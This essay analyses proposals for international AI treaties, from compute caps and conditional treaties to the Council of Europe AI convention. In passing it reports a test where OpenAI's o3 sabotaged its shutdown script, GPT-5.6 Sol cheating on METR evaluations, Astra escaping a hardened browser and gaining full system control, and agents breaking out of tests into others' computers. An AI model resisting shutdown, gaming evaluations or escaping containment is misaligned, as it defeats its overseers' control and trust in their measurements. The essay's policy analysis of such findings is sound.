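People who agree on a compute cap disagree about whether anyone should be allowed to exceed it. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a joint project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks. A treaty could bar everyone except the consortium from exceeding the cap. States would no longer fear that a rival was about to build AGI first, and they would give up less because each would have a share in whatever the consortium built.

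Opponents reply that the cap exists because nobody, including an international staff, knows how to build such a system safely. A system that would escape a private company's control would probably escape the staff's too. Opponents also see a dilemma in where to set the threshold. If it is so low that exceeding it is clearly safe, governments will want to exceed it for their own projects and will resent the consortium's monopoly. If it is so high that exceeding it might be fatal, the consortium should not exceed it either. A limit that applies to everyone is also easier to defend in public than one that exempts the consortium.

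The dilemma is a good argument but not quite conclusive. The threshold might be low because governments cannot supervise a thousand developers closely, while one carefully watched project could go somewhat further at acceptable risk. This reply works only if someone can tell how much further is safe. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, so the consortium would not know either.

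Their own draft is close to the strict position, but it has a loophole. Its exemptions are for types of activity, such as safety evaluations, medical technology or self-driving vehicles, which the technical body can allow above 10^24 FLOP. A globally monitored development project appears only among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions at the end of the halt. But the exemption clause also covers other activities that the head of the technical body considers safe, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes. If both governments wanted a joint project early, they could try to have it exempted under this clause.

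### The case for signing no limits

The second camp also expects dangerous work to move to whoever is free to do it, but it worries about members that cheat rather than states that stay out. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that any AI treaty with China would restrain only the United States. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, they say that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey the treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not have to.

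They add that China is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them. A limit that slowed everyone equally would still help the country trying to catch up, and would help it more if that country cheated. On this view, Beijing's calls for international rules are what one would expect from a country that is behind.

Dodge and Hochberg's historical cases are Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Germany broke the limits on its armed forces, the other powers knew, and nobody had the will to enforce the treaty. They say the Soviet record of compliance was also extremely poor, while US institutions kept the United States honest. They also argue that arms control stopped the honest side from learning about the weapons it had limited, while a side that cheated kept learning.

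Another argument is that AI differs from the weapons that treaties limit. A treaty can cap missiles because inspectors can count them. AI is a general-purpose capability, so the same model might write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could see. Dodge and Hochberg therefore call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument after a conversation with one of them, and that they edited it. That is no reason to dismiss the argument, which other people have also made.

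Critics of partial coverage also expect cooperation to spread the technology. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", a plan to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, and some of the equipment and trained staff later ended up in weapons programmes. MIRI's offer of computing power to new members resembles that plan, though the chips would stay in monitored facilities, making them harder for a member to divert.

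Instead of a treaty, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and to deny adversaries chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and talent. They cite estimates that Western control over these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. Under this policy, the United States would have to put pressure on its allies but would not need an agreement with China.

The US government also dislikes slowing down. In September 2026, Donald Trump vowed never to hold AI back, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Dodge and Hochberg trace the attitude to February 2025, when Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not safety. But a government can oppose a slowdown and still accept some agreements. The same administration opened a dialogue with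 Beijing, and Dodge and Hochberg criticise the administration for hoping that China will accept a "decent peace".

Washington has also placed some limits on its own companies. In the journal version of their article, Dodge and Hochberg describe a June 2026 letter in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled. Anthropic then withdrew the Mythos and Fable models from public release. The government had in effect restricted a leading American developer without getting anything from China in return. A treaty is supposed to avoid this kind of one-sided restraint.

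### Whether anyone can count AI

Scher and colleagues propose counting chips, which is a good answer to the claim that nobody can count and cap AI. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Inspectors at declared sites would check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables could prevent it. The treaty would stop people from making more powerful models, so it would not need to distinguish between uses of a finished model, such as writing a legal brief or a fraudulent email.

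This answer was stronger when they wrote it. They judged that the models of August 2025 were too weak for their ordinary use to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, and they warned that monitoring would become harder if models improved before a treaty took effect. Models have since improved, and in 2026 Claude Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws without further training. If an existing model can do serious harm, inspectors have to monitor how people use it, and Dodge and Hochberg's objection applies again.

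Dodge and Hochberg's preferred policy, unilateral export controls, depends on restricting the same chips. To show how badly current controls work, they cite three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. If smuggling and rented access would defeat a treaty, they could defeat export controls too. Dodge and Hochberg blame lax policing and want much stricter enforcement. They could fairly add that a seller can refuse a sale without entering China, while a treaty inspector has to get inside. But a treaty would at least put some inspectors in China, which export controls do not.

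### Whether the honest side loses

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let Washington check Beijing's compliance rather than trust it. Each government would keep its own intelligence effort, receive everything the technical body learns, and send inspectors to the other's declared facilities. A secret project would have to escape all of these checks. The draft also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum.

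One clause undercuts this by requiring the Executive Council's consensus for a special inspection. China sits on the council, so if the United States suspected an undeclared site there, Beijing could block the inspection, as Washington could if the roles were reversed. The suspicious side would then have only its own intelligence and whatever pressure it was willing to apply, which is roughly the position Dodge and Hochberg say it would have been in without a treaty. The website version handles this better because a majority of the council's fifteen members can order an inspection.

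The dispute about cheating reflects a disagreement about what a country would gain by winning the race. Dodge and Hochberg assume that the country with the best AI gains power over its rivals. Scher and colleagues think that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably escape its makers' control, so it would hardly matter which country built it first. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction enough to justify a halt. If they are right about the danger, an American victory would be a disaster for Americans too. But stopping while a rival carried on in secret would be the worst policy if the first superintelligence obeyed its owner.

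Dodge and Hochberg take loss of control seriously up to a point. They cite a 2025 Palisade Research test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such capabilities is "incredibly important", but their policy controls the spread only to adversaries. It offers little protection if an American system resists shutdown, and going as fast as possible would leave less time to notice the problem.

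### What would change the argument

MIRI's case against partial coverage depends on its expectation that rivals would soon catch up with developers who stopped. If the leading developers stopped for a year and their lead hardly shrank, a treaty that bound only a few companies would be much safer than MIRI believes, and negotiators could leave the rest of the world for later. MIRI's case would also be weaker if researchers whose work became illegal mostly switched to other subjects instead of moving abroad. The draft treaty itself would be undermined if a small team matched a leading model on a few dozen ordinary chips, because inspectors could not find every such team and even universal membership would not help much.

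Dodge and Hochberg predict that China will join an agreement only when it expects to gain. The case for signing nothing would look weaker if China accepted a limit that disadvantaged it more than it did the United States, or let foreign inspectors choose which of its data centres to visit. If Chinese developers caught up while the United States strictly enforced its export controls, Dodge and Hochberg's preferred policy of denial would have failed, and the case for a negotiated limit would be stronger.

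Some evidence would be harder to interpret. If inspectors found a hidden Chinese cluster, Dodge and Hochberg would say that China cheats, and MIRI could say that verification works. Which view this supported would depend on how long the cluster had been running and how much its owners had trained on it. The two governments could learn something about the risk of cheating before accepting any limit, by exchanging lists of their large data centres and checking each list against satellite images and power use. A list with several large omissions would support Dodge and Hochberg. An accurate list would be weaker evidence against them, since a government has less reason to lie about its data centres when there is no limit to evade.

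## The case for obligations triggered by capability

A government that expects superintelligence within five years and one that thinks it is decades away will not agree on a ban today. They might still sign a treaty whose main obligation takes effect only when AI reaches a stated capability. The sceptical government would expect to give up nothing for a long time, and the worried government would have a written commitment before it needed one.

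Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, argued in TIME in November 2024 that countries including the United States and China should agree now to halt potentially unsafe training once AI comes "too close to loss of control". He wrote that many people reject a global pause because AGI may still be a long way off and AI can do a lot of good in the meantime. But another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 invention behind today's language models, could perhaps bring AGI within a few months of training, leaving little time to negotiate. His proposal extends "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers had recommended earlier that year. These are promises that take effect if someone finds specified dangerous capabilities in a leading model.

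Barten left the hardest question, how close is too close, to AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced models. He suggested that a developer might continue if it could show a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which he gave as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. Engineers can estimate such a figure for a reactor because they know a lot about how its parts fail, but nobody has a comparably trusted method for an AI model.

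### The conditional treaty, step by step

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) turned the idea into a list of provisions in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Suppose Norland has joined their treaty and a company there plans a large training run.

Oversight starts when a training run passes a compute threshold, which stands in for capability. The safety institutes set the threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it as methods improve. They may add other measures. The threshold applies to companies and governments, ideally including the armed forces, and an international research project is not exempt.

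Public evaluators test the model during training, at intervals that the institutes approve. They get more access than an ordinary user and can examine some or all of the model's inner workings. They may also demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set level. Accredited private firms can check whether the company protects the model from theft and manages risk properly. Cloud providers report how much computing power their customers use, and the authorities track shipments of AI chips.

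If an institute finds that the model poses an unacceptable risk, Norland's government must make sure that development stops. Scholefield and colleagues are not quite consistent about who has the power to stop it. Their abstract gives the institutes "authority to pause development", while their recommendations leave enforcement to the states. The recommendations seem more realistic, since a testing institute has no police, but they would let a government ignore its own institute.

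The treaty is less conditional than its name suggests, because companies above the threshold face audits from the first day and only the halt depends on a finding of danger. That finding is a judgment about risk and isn't tied to a fixed test score.

The provisions also leave a gap between two standards of proof. The institute "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the state has to stop the work only if the institute determines that the model does. Evaluators will often be unable to justify either conclusion. In that case, the work stops if the company bears the burden of proof but continues if the institute bears it.

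Scholefield and colleagues describe the same disagreement among other writers. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, as companies in other high-risk industries do, though they accept that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger. He points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless, since it might answer biology questions well without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. He would therefore work backwards from evidence that would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon.

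Another difficulty is that the institutes are national. The most in-depth tests need security clearances, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. China would then have to accept an American agency's word that an American model was safe to continue, and the United States would have to accept China's word about Chinese models. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official institute, although five Chinese organisations did similar work between them.

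A reader commented below the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* that dominant countries resist burdens that fall mostly on them, as large polluters have resisted limits on carbon. A conditional treaty partly addresses this political problem by postponing the largest burden, a halt. But the delay probably makes a halt more expensive, because the leading companies may be earning far more from their models by the time it is due.

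### Limits that loosen on a condition

Under Finke's relaxation conditions, the limit applies from the start and governments raise it once a condition is met. Barten's original proposal works the other way round, letting training continue until someone finds that it is dangerous. The main difference is that, while nobody knows whether training is safe, Barten's proposal allows it and a limit like Finke's restricts it.

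Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a cap on training compute, that some weaker states have not, and that no party can remotely switch off another's data centres. A government would then comply mainly to protect its reputation.

He judges possible conditions by four criteria, here in his order of importance:

- **Accuracy:** the condition reflects the real risk, even if companies try to satisfy it without reducing the danger.
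- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a government that changes its mind has a plausible way out.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
- **Precedent:** states have used something similar successfully.

He then rates seven types of condition, including having no condition, in which case the cap lasts unless the parties agree to end it.

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
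|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit, then a vote on extension | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal by a state after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness (safety research and society's resilience) | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new organisation specifies later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |
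| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |

Some of these ratings are too generous. Finke rates "no AI-related incidents" as highly verifiable, but he also says that it may be unclear whether a system or its user caused the harm, and that someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident. A database he cites counted 370 incidents in 2025, so a condition of no incidents might never be met. Any milder version would need a scale of severity, which the parties could dispute.

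Progress in preparedness deserves its high mark for accuracy only if the test used to measure it is good. Finke discusses an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. No tester succeeded on all ten questions, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that made the first test its condition could have raised the cap because of a defence that failed within days of public testing.

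An expert council could instead decide whether to lift the cap, perhaps by comparing the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without it. But governments could easily disagree with the council's forecast or care more about unemployment than extinction. Finke considers giving the council narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove mathematically that a system will not produce certain outputs. Many developers think such proofs are infeasible for useful systems, so requiring one might keep the cap in place forever.

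His ratings for precedent are also questionable. He rates "no condition" medium in the table and low in the text. He gives a fixed time limit the highest rating, but New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is a discouraging recent example. The two countries extended it once, Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired. He is right that preparedness has little precedent, because none of the treaties he surveyed ends when the parties have met a stated goal.

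A cap with no withdrawal clause would also be harder to leave than Finke suggests. If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally rules it out, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state can also leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks this might cover an outsider that gains a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But the change must be one that the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating an AI treaty today would foresee that possibility.

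### Five years, then two more

Finke recommends a combination. The cap would last five years. At the start, the parties would create an organisation to propose conditions for raising it. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for another two or end it. If extraordinary events occurred, any party could leave with four months' notice.

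The plan is attractive because the limit applies while people work out when to lift it, whereas a framework convention often leaves firm limits until later. But it depends on conditions that nobody has written yet, so Finke could not rate them for accuracy, the criterion he puts first.

It also favors any government that wants the cap gone. Since the agreement ends after five years and even the extension needs consent, that government could reject every proposed condition and wait. Companies that expected this could spend the fifth year buying chips and preparing large training runs, a problem Finke raises about fixed time limits. He suggests that a chosen subset of the parties could approve the conditions. That would make it harder for one country to block them, but neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a subset that leaves it out.

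The notice period is based on an estimate of how fast an outsider could catch up. Finke imagines a country that has just acquired enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest anyone has built a leading data centre so far is around four months, so members who gave notice at once could be free of the limit before the outsider was ready. If no outsider could plausibly catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

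Four months is also all the warning the other members would get if the United States or China left. A departing member would already have its data centres and could prepare its code and data during the notice period, so it might start a large training run the day the notice expired. A longer period would protect the remaining members better, but it would leave them exposed for longer to the outsider Finke has in mind. He is probably right that some governments would refuse to join without a quick exit.

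### Whether anyone can tell that a capability has been reached

Both designs need someone to decide whether a condition has been met. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, showed how hard this can be when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. To calculate it, METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

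The model cheated often. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's usual rule, gave about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

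If the Testing Treaty had imposed a duty at 50 hours, one method would have placed the model below the threshold and the other two above it. Drafters could specify how to count cheating, but they would have to anticipate how models would cheat several years later. The developer and the regulator would also have opposing incentives when choosing a method.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It based this judgment on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise placed the model below High, the level under Critical. So a failed measurement need not prevent a sensible decision when a model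 seems far from the threshold. It matters much more when the model is close, which is when the parties to a treaty would need a reliable measurement.

METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review and approve its report. METR says the review did not alter its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Treaty evaluators would need the right to tell the other parties about a result that the developer or its government disliked.

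OpenAI's next large model, Astra, is a more encouraging case. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and continued its tests.

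On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the level. Astra had a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the test material might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and while taking it Astra also found and used two previously unknown ones. In expert-led trials, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

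A working attack is better evidence for a treaty to rely on than a time horizon, because other engineers can run the attack to check it. This is close to what Righetti wanted. Extrapolating from a browser and an operating system to "many" critical systems still takes judgment, and a government that wanted to avoid a duty could dispute the word "many" for months.

OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding. It released Astra two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The release did not break OpenAI's rules, which call for stronger safeguards at the Critical level, because OpenAI had concluded that Astra's were sufficient. It had also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August and restricted who could use the most dangerous abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. But OpenAI,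 which wanted to sell the model, decided both that it was dangerous and that it was safe enough to sell.

Treaty drafters could copy the interim stage by making the duty to secure a model begin as soon as evaluators cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Nobody could then delay the duty by asking for more tests. Some harmless models would be restricted, but that seems acceptable if the restrictions last only a few weeks. Halting a whole industry on the same evidence would be harder to justify.

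### Whether the promise lasts

OpenAI's threshold required safeguards that the company could build within weeks. Anthropic had made a more demanding promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. The policy matched levels of capability to levels of protection, and the company committed to pause if a model reached a level before the protections were ready. Semafor called this a "binary trigger".

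On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached one threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no general pledge to pause. It also drops the entry-level threshold, and the next threshold for AI research is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The old policy used that test for a higher level.

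The timing looks bad, though it does not prove that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid crossing it. The company had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for each clearly stronger model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic justified the rewrite by citing competition. It argued that a developer that paused alone would let less careful ones set the pace, which resembles MIRI's case against partial treaties. It added that the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

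*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, shows that the pledge had been weakening for some time. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The 2024 version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. That version also turned a threshold for AI that could replicate and survive on its own into a "checkpoint", which triggered only more testing and preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that models at that level did not need the stronger protections.

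Williams and Freund also discuss a flaw in the old design that matters for treaties. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could force a very expensive response. They disliked losing the pledge to pause, since an actual pause would have been a strong public signal of danger, but they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. On balance, they prefer that a company state honestly what it will do rather than make a promise it would break.

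Supporters of a conditional treaty can reasonably reply that Anthropic abandoned its pledge because its competitors had not made the same one, and a treaty would bind them as well. Anthropic's new policy contains a small version of this bargain. The company will delay its most capable models if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has convincing protections and its own are not yet as good. It also promises to delay if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that its model is safe.

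A treaty is also much harder to rewrite than a company's policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting a trust that oversees the company, and the new text can take effect on the day it is published. A government that wanted to raise a treaty's threshold would remain bound by the old one until the other parties agreed. This would be a drawback if the original threshold was poorly chosen, as Anthropic decided its threshold for self-replicating AI had been.

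But a government can escape a treaty without rewriting it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict defences against long-range missiles for an unlimited period, but either side could leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The United States left in 2002, after President George W. Bush argued that the treaty stopped the country from developing protection against terrorists and hostile states. The treaty had lasted thirty years, but it ended when one party wanted missile defences enough to withdraw.

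A country could also avoid its obligations less openly, by denying that the trigger has been met. The country with the most advanced companies would have Anthropic's old incentive on a much larger scale, and under Scholefield and colleagues' treaty its own institute would probably run the decisive tests. Evaluators from a rival country would be less likely to ignore evidence that the trigger had been met, though they might exaggerate the danger to slow a competitor. How much the trigger requires probably matters as much as who runs the tests. OpenAI may have found it easier to declare its Critical level reached because doing so led to a few weeks of extra work on safeguards rather than an indefinite halt.

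## Letting each party choose what is covered

Negotiators who cannot agree on one trigger, or on one list of duties, can let each government choose. Suppose the Testing Treaty listed ten tests, for hacking, help with biological weapons, deception and other dangers, and required each party to apply any four. Estmark, which has stayed out because it legislates slowly, could join at once with four tests that its universities already run. But a government that chooses freely will probably choose whatever is easiest. If every party did so, the treaty would change very little, and two parties might have no test in common.

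### A menu with a minimum

The European Social Charter, a Council of Europe treaty on labour and welfare rights, has let each party choose among its provisions since 1961. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union.

The 1961 Charter contains 19 articles of binding rights, divided into 72 paragraphs. A state must accept at least five of seven core articles, which cover the right to work, the right to organise, collective bargaining, social security, social and medical assistance, protection of the family, and protection of migrant workers. It can choose freely from the rest, but must accept at least ten articles or 45 paragraphs in total. The revised Charter of 1996 has 31 articles and 98 paragraphs. Its core adds the protection of children and equal treatment of the sexes at work, for a total of nine articles. A state must accept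 six of these, and at least 16 articles or 63 paragraphs overall.

A state can therefore leave out more than a third of the paragraphs in either version. But the minimum also guarantees some overlap, which the invented menu of ten tests does not. Two states that each accept five of the same seven articles, or six of the same nine, must have at least three in common.

A government can accept more provisions later by notifying the Council of Europe's Secretary General, without a vote by the other parties. It can drop provisions only at set intervals, and it must keep at least the minimum number. The Council of Europe can also ask it from time to time to report on the provisions it has not accepted and explain why.

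None of this forces a government to add anything. To judge whether the menu leads states to accept more over time, it is better to count the provisions they add in later years than the total they have accepted, because a government may have accepted them all on the day it joined. Even the count of later additions could mislead, since a government may accept a provision only after changing its own law for other reasons.

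### What the AI convention asks of everyone

The Council of Europe also produced the first binding international treaty on AI, a framework convention meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people use AI. Its parties choose what is covered in a quite different way. The organisation's 46 members negotiated it with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Canada. They adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce the text.

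The convention's main duties protect people from harm caused by AI systems. Each party must have measures to identify and reduce risks to human rights, and must require testing before first use "where appropriate". If an AI system largely decides someone's case, that person should get enough information to contest the decision and have somewhere to complain. Parties must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses they think are incompatible with human rights. The convention does not set a compute threshold or limit how powerful a model may be.

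Article 3(1)(a) applies these duties in full to public authorities. The explanatory report to the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) defines the term broadly, to include municipalities, independent public bodies and private persons who exercise official powers. The duties also cover companies working for a public authority, so a government cannot avoid them by hiring a contractor to run its welfare system.

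Even here, governments have a lot of freedom. A party must "adopt or maintain" measures, so its existing laws may be enough. According to the explanatory report, official guidance and other measures without legal force can also satisfy the duty, and the treaty is not meant to create new human rights. A government with good existing law could probably ratify without changing much.

### Two options for private companies

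The more important choice concerns companies not working for the state. Suppose Norland ratifies the convention, and its tax office buys fraud-detection software from a local company. Article 3(1)(a) covers that use. The company then sells the same software to a bank, which uses it to refuse loans. The bank's use falls under Article 3(1)(b), which obliges Norland to "address risks and impacts" from private AI but lets it decide how.

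Norland can apply the convention's main chapters to companies, in which case a customer whom the bank refuses should be able to learn why and complain to an authority. It can instead take "other appropriate measures". It must announce its choice in a declaration when it signs or ratifies.

The convention does not define "other appropriate measures". The explanatory report states that these can be administrative or voluntary, and that the obligation does not necessarily require new legislation. Norland might therefore comply by encouraging its banks to adopt a code of conduct. Norland's other human rights obligations would still apply, but the convention would give the bank's customer no specific procedure for contesting the refusal.

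A party can change its declaration at any time. The drafters hoped that governments would use this freedom to widen their coverage. They wrote in the explanatory report that they expect parties that start with other measures to develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector evolves. But the report states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, and the article on declarations sets no review deadline.

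The treaty also allows changes in either direction. A government that had applied the main chapters to its companies could file a new declaration and switch to other measures. It would still have to address the risks, but it could switch at any time, whereas the Social Charter lets parties drop a provision only at set intervals. A company deciding whether to build a complaints system for its customers might reasonably wonder whether the duty would last beyond the next election.

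### What the signatories have declared

So far only three signatories have published their choice, and their choices differ, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database.

| Signatory | Date of declaration | Choice for private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | September 2024 | Apply the main chapters |
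| Ukraine | May 2025 | Take other appropriate measures |
| EU | May 2026 | Apply the main chapters through the EU's AI Act |

Norway declared without qualification that it will apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI, the main chapters, to the activities of private actors.

The EU makes the same promise, but for companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. It will keep the promise by implementing the AI Act, its detailed law on AI, and adds that other EU laws may contribute. One advantage is that companies can look up their duties in a statute that regulators enforce. The promise also covers American and Chinese companies when they sell AI in the EU, whatever their own governments decide about the convention. But the listed activities do not include developing a system before it goes on sale. And because the declaration relies on the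 AI Act, EU lawmakers could weaken companies' duties by amending the act, without filing a new declaration. The treaty would limit them only if their changes meant the EU was no longer applying the treaty's principles.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025) contains nearly the same declaration that the EU filed ten months later.

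Ukraine promises other appropriate measures but names none, so other governments cannot tell from the declaration what a Ukrainian company has to do. That makes it hard to judge later whether Ukraine has kept its word. Ukraine may have good reasons to leave its options open during a war, and it may well adopt strict rules.

The remaining signatories do not have to choose until they ratify. The most informative declarations would come from the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, by Babická and Giacomin, cites media reports that these four states argued during the negotiations for leaving out companies that do not act for public authorities. Article 3(1)(b) looks like a compromise between them and the states that wanted equal duties for everyone. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention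 on Artificial Intelligence* also traces the treaty's handling of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it.

### Security, research and defence

Three other limits apply without any declaration.

A party need not apply the convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, whether an intelligence agency or a private company carries them out (Article 3(2)). The activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. According to the explanatory report, the convention still covers ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake, and dual-use systems when their purpose is not national security. The convention therefore covers a face-recognition system that helps police find burglars, but may not cover the same system when police use it to look for spies.

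Article 3(3) leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But once a system becomes available, it must in principle comply with the convention, and the explanatory report extends this to its design and development. So a developer who ignored discrimination while training a hiring tool would have to deal with the problem before selling it.

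The exemption works less well for dangers that arise before release. If an AI agent breaks out of a test and into other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents have done, the exception for risky testing might bring the test back under the treaty. But it is hard to know in advance which tests could lead to this, and the treaty gives no method for deciding.

Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether and, unlike the national security exemption, has no condition about respecting human rights. The drafters copied the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's scope. They add in the explanatory report that other international law still covers military AI.

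### Federal states and other reservations

A country normally cannot excuse a breach by blaming one of its provinces, but Article 33 lets federal states narrow their duties a little further. They can reserve the right to take on only those obligations that fit the division of power between their central government and constituent states. The convention must still apply to the central government.

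Suppose Norland is a federation whose provinces run the schools, and one province uses AI to grade final exams. If Norland has made this reservation and its constitution does not oblige the province to legislate, the central government only has to inform the province about the relevant provisions, recommend them and encourage it to act. The province could refuse, and the convention would then not protect its students.

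A state can make this reservation only when it signs or ratifies. The Dutch database shows no such reservation by any of the federal signatories, which include the United States, Canada and Switzerland, but they could still make one when they ratify.

Article 34 forbids every other reservation. A government hardly needs one, because the text already lets it choose what to do about companies and leave out national security. But the ban does stop governments from adding further exceptions. For example, a party could not refuse the duty to let people complain about decisions by public authorities.

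A party may also leave the whole treaty at any time. Its duties stop applying on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends.

### Whether the exceptions hollow out the treaty

Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, worry most about companies because companies build and run so much AI. If neither the treaty nor the explanatory report explains what counts as an appropriate measure, people cannot predict what protection they will have. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, thinks the flexible, technology-neutral principles make the treaty more robust, but expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit its effect. Every party must address private risks somehow, so "exemption" is a little strong, but the practical difference may be small if a government can meet that duty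 with a voluntary code.

Babická and Giacomin contrast the national security exemption with the approach of the European Court of Human Rights, which generally asks whether a security measure that restricts a right such as privacy is lawful, necessary and proportionate. They accept that the court has not always been consistent, but Article 3(2) removes a whole field from the convention without any such test. On research, they note that an earlier draft explicitly covered the design and development of AI systems, and argue that leaving research out means nobody checks a system's compliance with human rights at the start. On defence, they point out that military technology is often put to civilian use later, and that human rights still apply in military matters. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states suspend some rights in wartime, which would be pointless if it did not otherwise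 apply then.

The drafters' main reply is that existing law still applies despite the exceptions. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, security measures that interfere with human rights must still be lawful, necessary and proportionate where a state's other treaties require it. If a German intelligence agency used AI to read private messages, the European Court of Human Rights could still review its conduct.

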